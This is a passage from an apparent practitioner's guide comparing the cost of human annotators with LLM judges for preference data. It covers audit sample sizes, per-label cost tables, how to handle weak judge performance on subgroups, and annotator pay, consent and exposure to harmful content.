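| Staff cost | $5,760 | $3,360 | $5,280 |
| Labels | $6,857 | $173 | $613 |
| **Total** | **$12,617** | **$3,533** | **$5,893** |

The crowd's labels cost 40 times as much as the judge's, but the whole crowd project costs less than four times as much as the judge project. For a project this small, the guide will probably cost more than the judge.

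Annotators also need paid time to read the guide. If each person labels six pairs, as in PrivacyAlign, 8,000 labels take 1,333 people, and paying each of them for five minutes of reading adds about $1,900. At 40 pairs each, 200 people are enough and the reading costs about $290.

Generating the responses is usually cheap. Four responses to each of 4,000 prompts come to about 5 million tokens, which would cost around $6 at Luna's price. It costs more if the model reasons at length or if the team samples many candidates to find good pairs, as ActiveUltraFeedback does.

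### How large an audit needs to be

An audit estimates how often the judge agrees with people. For an expected agreement rate *p* and a margin of error *d*, the number of pairs needed for 95% confidence is:

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2} = \frac{3.84 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}{0.05^2} \approx 246$$

246 pairs are enough to measure an agreement rate of about 80% to within 5 points. A margin of 10 points takes only 62 pairs, while a margin of 3 points takes 683. The size of the dataset hardly matters. Correcting for a dataset of 3,000 pairs lowers the number from 246 to 228, and for 100,000 pairs it would still be about 246.

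The team should draw the pairs at random from those it plans to train on and hide the judge's verdicts from the annotators. The audit budget covers two labels per pair, because the judge's 80% agreement with annotators means little without knowing how often annotators agree with each other. If two annotators agree on 78% of the same pairs, the judge is doing about as well as another annotator, but if they agree on 92%, its verdicts fail to reflect something that people notice. Allowing for 4% of pairs lost to careless work, the audit costs $439 at crowd pay.

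Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but not very biased, and synthetic data is the reverse. Noise in 246 human labels largely averages out, so even a small audit can reveal a bias that the judge repeats across thousands of pairs.

If the team rewrites the judge's prompt after reading the audited pairs, it needs a new sample to measure the result, because the revised prompt will look better than it is on the pairs used to revise it. Two audits cost about $880, still much less than labelling every pair by hand.

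### When the judge fails on one kind of prompt

Suppose a fifth of a cooking assistant's prompts concern food safety, and the judge agrees with annotators on 60% of these pairs and 85% of the others. Overall agreement is 80%, which looks acceptable.

About 49 of the 246 audited pairs would be about food safety, so the 60% has a margin of error of about 14 points. That is still precise enough to show that the judge does worse there than on the other prompts. Small groups can also score badly by chance. If a team sorts its audit into ten kinds of prompt with 25 pairs each, and the judge's true agreement rate is 80% for all of them, there is a 38% chance that at least one kind scores 64% or lower. It makes sense to label another 50 pairs of the low-scoring kind before changing anything.

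The team should then read the disagreements, because the cause determines what to do:

- If the annotators also disagree with each other, the guide probably lacks a rule. Buying more human labels won't help until someone adds it.
- If the judge gets facts wrong, a reference answer may fix the problem at little cost. Checking answers against known correct ones raised the cost per prompt from only ¥0.32 to ¥0.35 for Li and colleagues.
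- If the annotators get facts wrong, the team needs experts or gold labels, since a crowd worker may know less about food poisoning than the judge does.
- If the judge still misses something that people reliably notice, people should label that kind of prompt.

Sending the 600 food-safety pairs to crowd workers, with two labels each, would cost $1,371 and bring the total for labels and audit to about $1,980. Sending them to experts would cost $6,857 and bring the total to about $7,470, which is still less than a quarter of the price of having experts label all 3,000 pairs.

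This treatment could have helped with one group of Li and colleagues' prompts. Besides mathematics and multiple-choice questions, they checked a mix of reasoning, reading comprehension and summary tasks, where ChatGPT's labels were only 57% accurate. They had no special procedure for these tasks and left the labels unchanged.

A team can also divide the work pair by pair. Lambert cites research in which people label a set of difficult items and a model labels the rest. The hard part is deciding which items are difficult. Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *StoryAlign*, used disagreement among judges to decide this when they built a test of reward models for fiction. Four judge models each ranked four stories written for the same premise. If the judges put roughly 80% or more of the story pairs in the same order, annotators only checked the combined ranking. Otherwise, annotators ranked the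 stories themselves.

Of 624 sets of stories, 230 needed full human annotation. Checking the judges' ranking of the other 394 took about 30% less time than ranking them from scratch, so the procedure saved only about a fifth of the human work on these sets. An error shared by all four judges could easily survive the check, because annotators saw the judges' ranking first and the researchers kept it if an annotator couldn't decide. A team that uses this method still needs a small audit in which people don't see the judges' ranking.

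### Reported costs as a check

| Source | Date of the prices | What the price covers | People | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 2023 | One pair of summaries | $0.67 | $0.06 |
| Li and colleagues | 2024 | Nine responses to one prompt | ¥227 for all 36 pairs, three labels each | ¥0.32 |
| Xia and colleagues | 2026 | 1,133 sets of four stories | About $10,000 | Not reported |
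| Lambert | 2026 | One label | $1 to over $10 | Under $0.01 |
| Lambert | 2026 | A smaller vendor contract | About $500,000 | None |

Lee and colleagues calculated the $0.67 from an average of 304 words per item and Google Cloud's annotation price of about $0.11 per 50 words. At that rate, a 525-word pair would cost $1.15, not far from the $0.86 for one crowd label in the budget above. Their estimate excludes the cost of training annotators, hiring experts and setting up the judge.

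Lee's $0.06 for the judge is almost the same as the price per usable pair with Opus 5.5 in 2026. Tokens have become much cheaper since 2023, when GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, but longer reasoning uses up most of the savings. Lee's estimate used an 830-token prompt and a 61-token explanation, while the budget above allows 1,000 tokens of output for reasoning. With Lee's token counts, Opus 5.5 would cost about $0.009 per pair, which fits Lambert's figure of under a cent.

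Li and colleagues put the total for human labels at about ¥150 per prompt, but at their own price of ¥6.3 per pair, 36 pairs cost ¥227. By either figure, human labels cost hundreds of times as much as the judge's. The gap is larger than in Google's estimate partly because three people labelled each pair and the judge was the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The $10,000 for *StoryAlign* covers the annotation platform as well as the annotators, who were students of English. It comes to about $8.80 per set of one preferred story and three rejected ones. Each set makes three pairs, at about $2.90 each, which is more than the crowd estimate of $2.29. The money didn't pay for the 100,000 training pairs, which the researchers built automatically from popular stories, rewrites and model-written text.

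At the expert price of $11.43 per pair, Lambert's $500,000 contract would buy about 44,000 pairs, roughly as many as HelpSteer3 contains. Such a contract typically runs for six weeks with weekly deliveries. Vendors schedule mathematics and coding specialists weeks ahead, so a team that isn't ready can't always postpone. The standard terms often forbid publishing the data. Some customers have had to threaten legal action to get what they paid for.

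### How expertise and length change the ratio

A human label costs the annotator's time multiplied by their hourly pay, so a label from an expert costs several times more than one from a crowd worker. For a label from a language model, the price per token is the same whether the question is about a recipe or taxes, although a harder question may use more reasoning tokens.

People also need nearly seven times as long for each label when responses are ten times as long. The judge's cost often rises less steeply, because it reads more input but needs about the same amount of reasoning, which accounts for most of its cost on short texts. The table compares one human label with a verdict from Opus 5.5 in both orders, before the team discards any pairs.

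| Responses | Crowd label | Expert label | Opus 5.5 | Crowd cost compared with Opus | Expert cost compared with Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 225 words each | $0.86 | $4.29 | $0.05 | 16 times | 82 times |
| 2,250 words each | $5.71 | $28.57 | $0.10 | 60 times | 300 times |

The second row assumes that people read everything, which takes about 20 minutes per pair. In practice many will skim, so their labels will be cheaper but worse. Very long texts can also make a model judge more expensive. Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much for prompts of more than 100,000 tokens, which could affect teams that compare long agent transcripts.

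The judge saves the most money on specialist and very long material, where a team may have the least reason to trust it. The savings can pay for a more careful audit. Having experts audit 246 of the short pairs costs about $2,200, or 6% of the price of having them label the whole dataset.

### Pay, consent and harmful text

A low price per label can mean annotators earn less than the advertised rate. At $12 an hour and three minutes per label, they earn $0.60 per label. If each label takes five minutes instead, they earn $7.20 an hour, which is below Prolific's minimum. Prolific calculates hourly pay from the median time people take, not the researcher's estimate. Raising the pay to $1 per label would restore the $12 rate and increase the crowd budget from $6,857 to $11,429.

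Prolific's *Study cost* recommends a small pilot to measure how long the task takes before setting the pay. If the pay is based on the median time, half of the annotators will take longer and earn less than the target hourly rate. Many of them will be the most careful readers, so a team that pays a fixed sum per label should base it on a time somewhat longer than the median.

The recommended rate in pounds is £9 an hour, which is below the UK's minimum wage of over £12 for adult employees, though that law doesn't cover self-employed participants. Prolific cites a study of Mechanical Turk workers in which fair pay and realistic time estimates had a large effect on the quality of their work. A team should also pay people whose labels it discards, unless it has clear evidence that they cheated. The budget above already includes the 4% of pairs that are discarded.

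Annotators can only consent properly if they know what their labels are for. The recruitment page should explain that the labels will train a language model, whether a company will sell that model, and whether the team plans to publish the data. People sometimes explain a choice by mentioning their own illness or religion, so someone has to read the written reasons and remove such details before the team publishes any. The team also has to store labels so it can delete one person's work if they withdraw, and tell annotators that it can't recall a dataset once others have downloaded it.

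Some projects also need annotators to read violent, sexual or hateful text. The recruitment page should say so, so that people can decide whether to take part. A model can screen for the worst material. Xia and colleagues used GPT-4o to check their human-written stories for violent or explicit content, and it flagged none. Using a judge model for labelling also reduces how much harmful text people have to read. If a fifth of the pairs contain such text, crowd workers would produce about 1,600 labels on those pairs, compared with about 100 in an audit.

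Annotators should be able to skip an upsetting pair without losing pay, because otherwise those who need the money most will be least able to refuse. If they skipped one in ten of those 1,600 labels, paying for the skipped ones would cost the team about $140.
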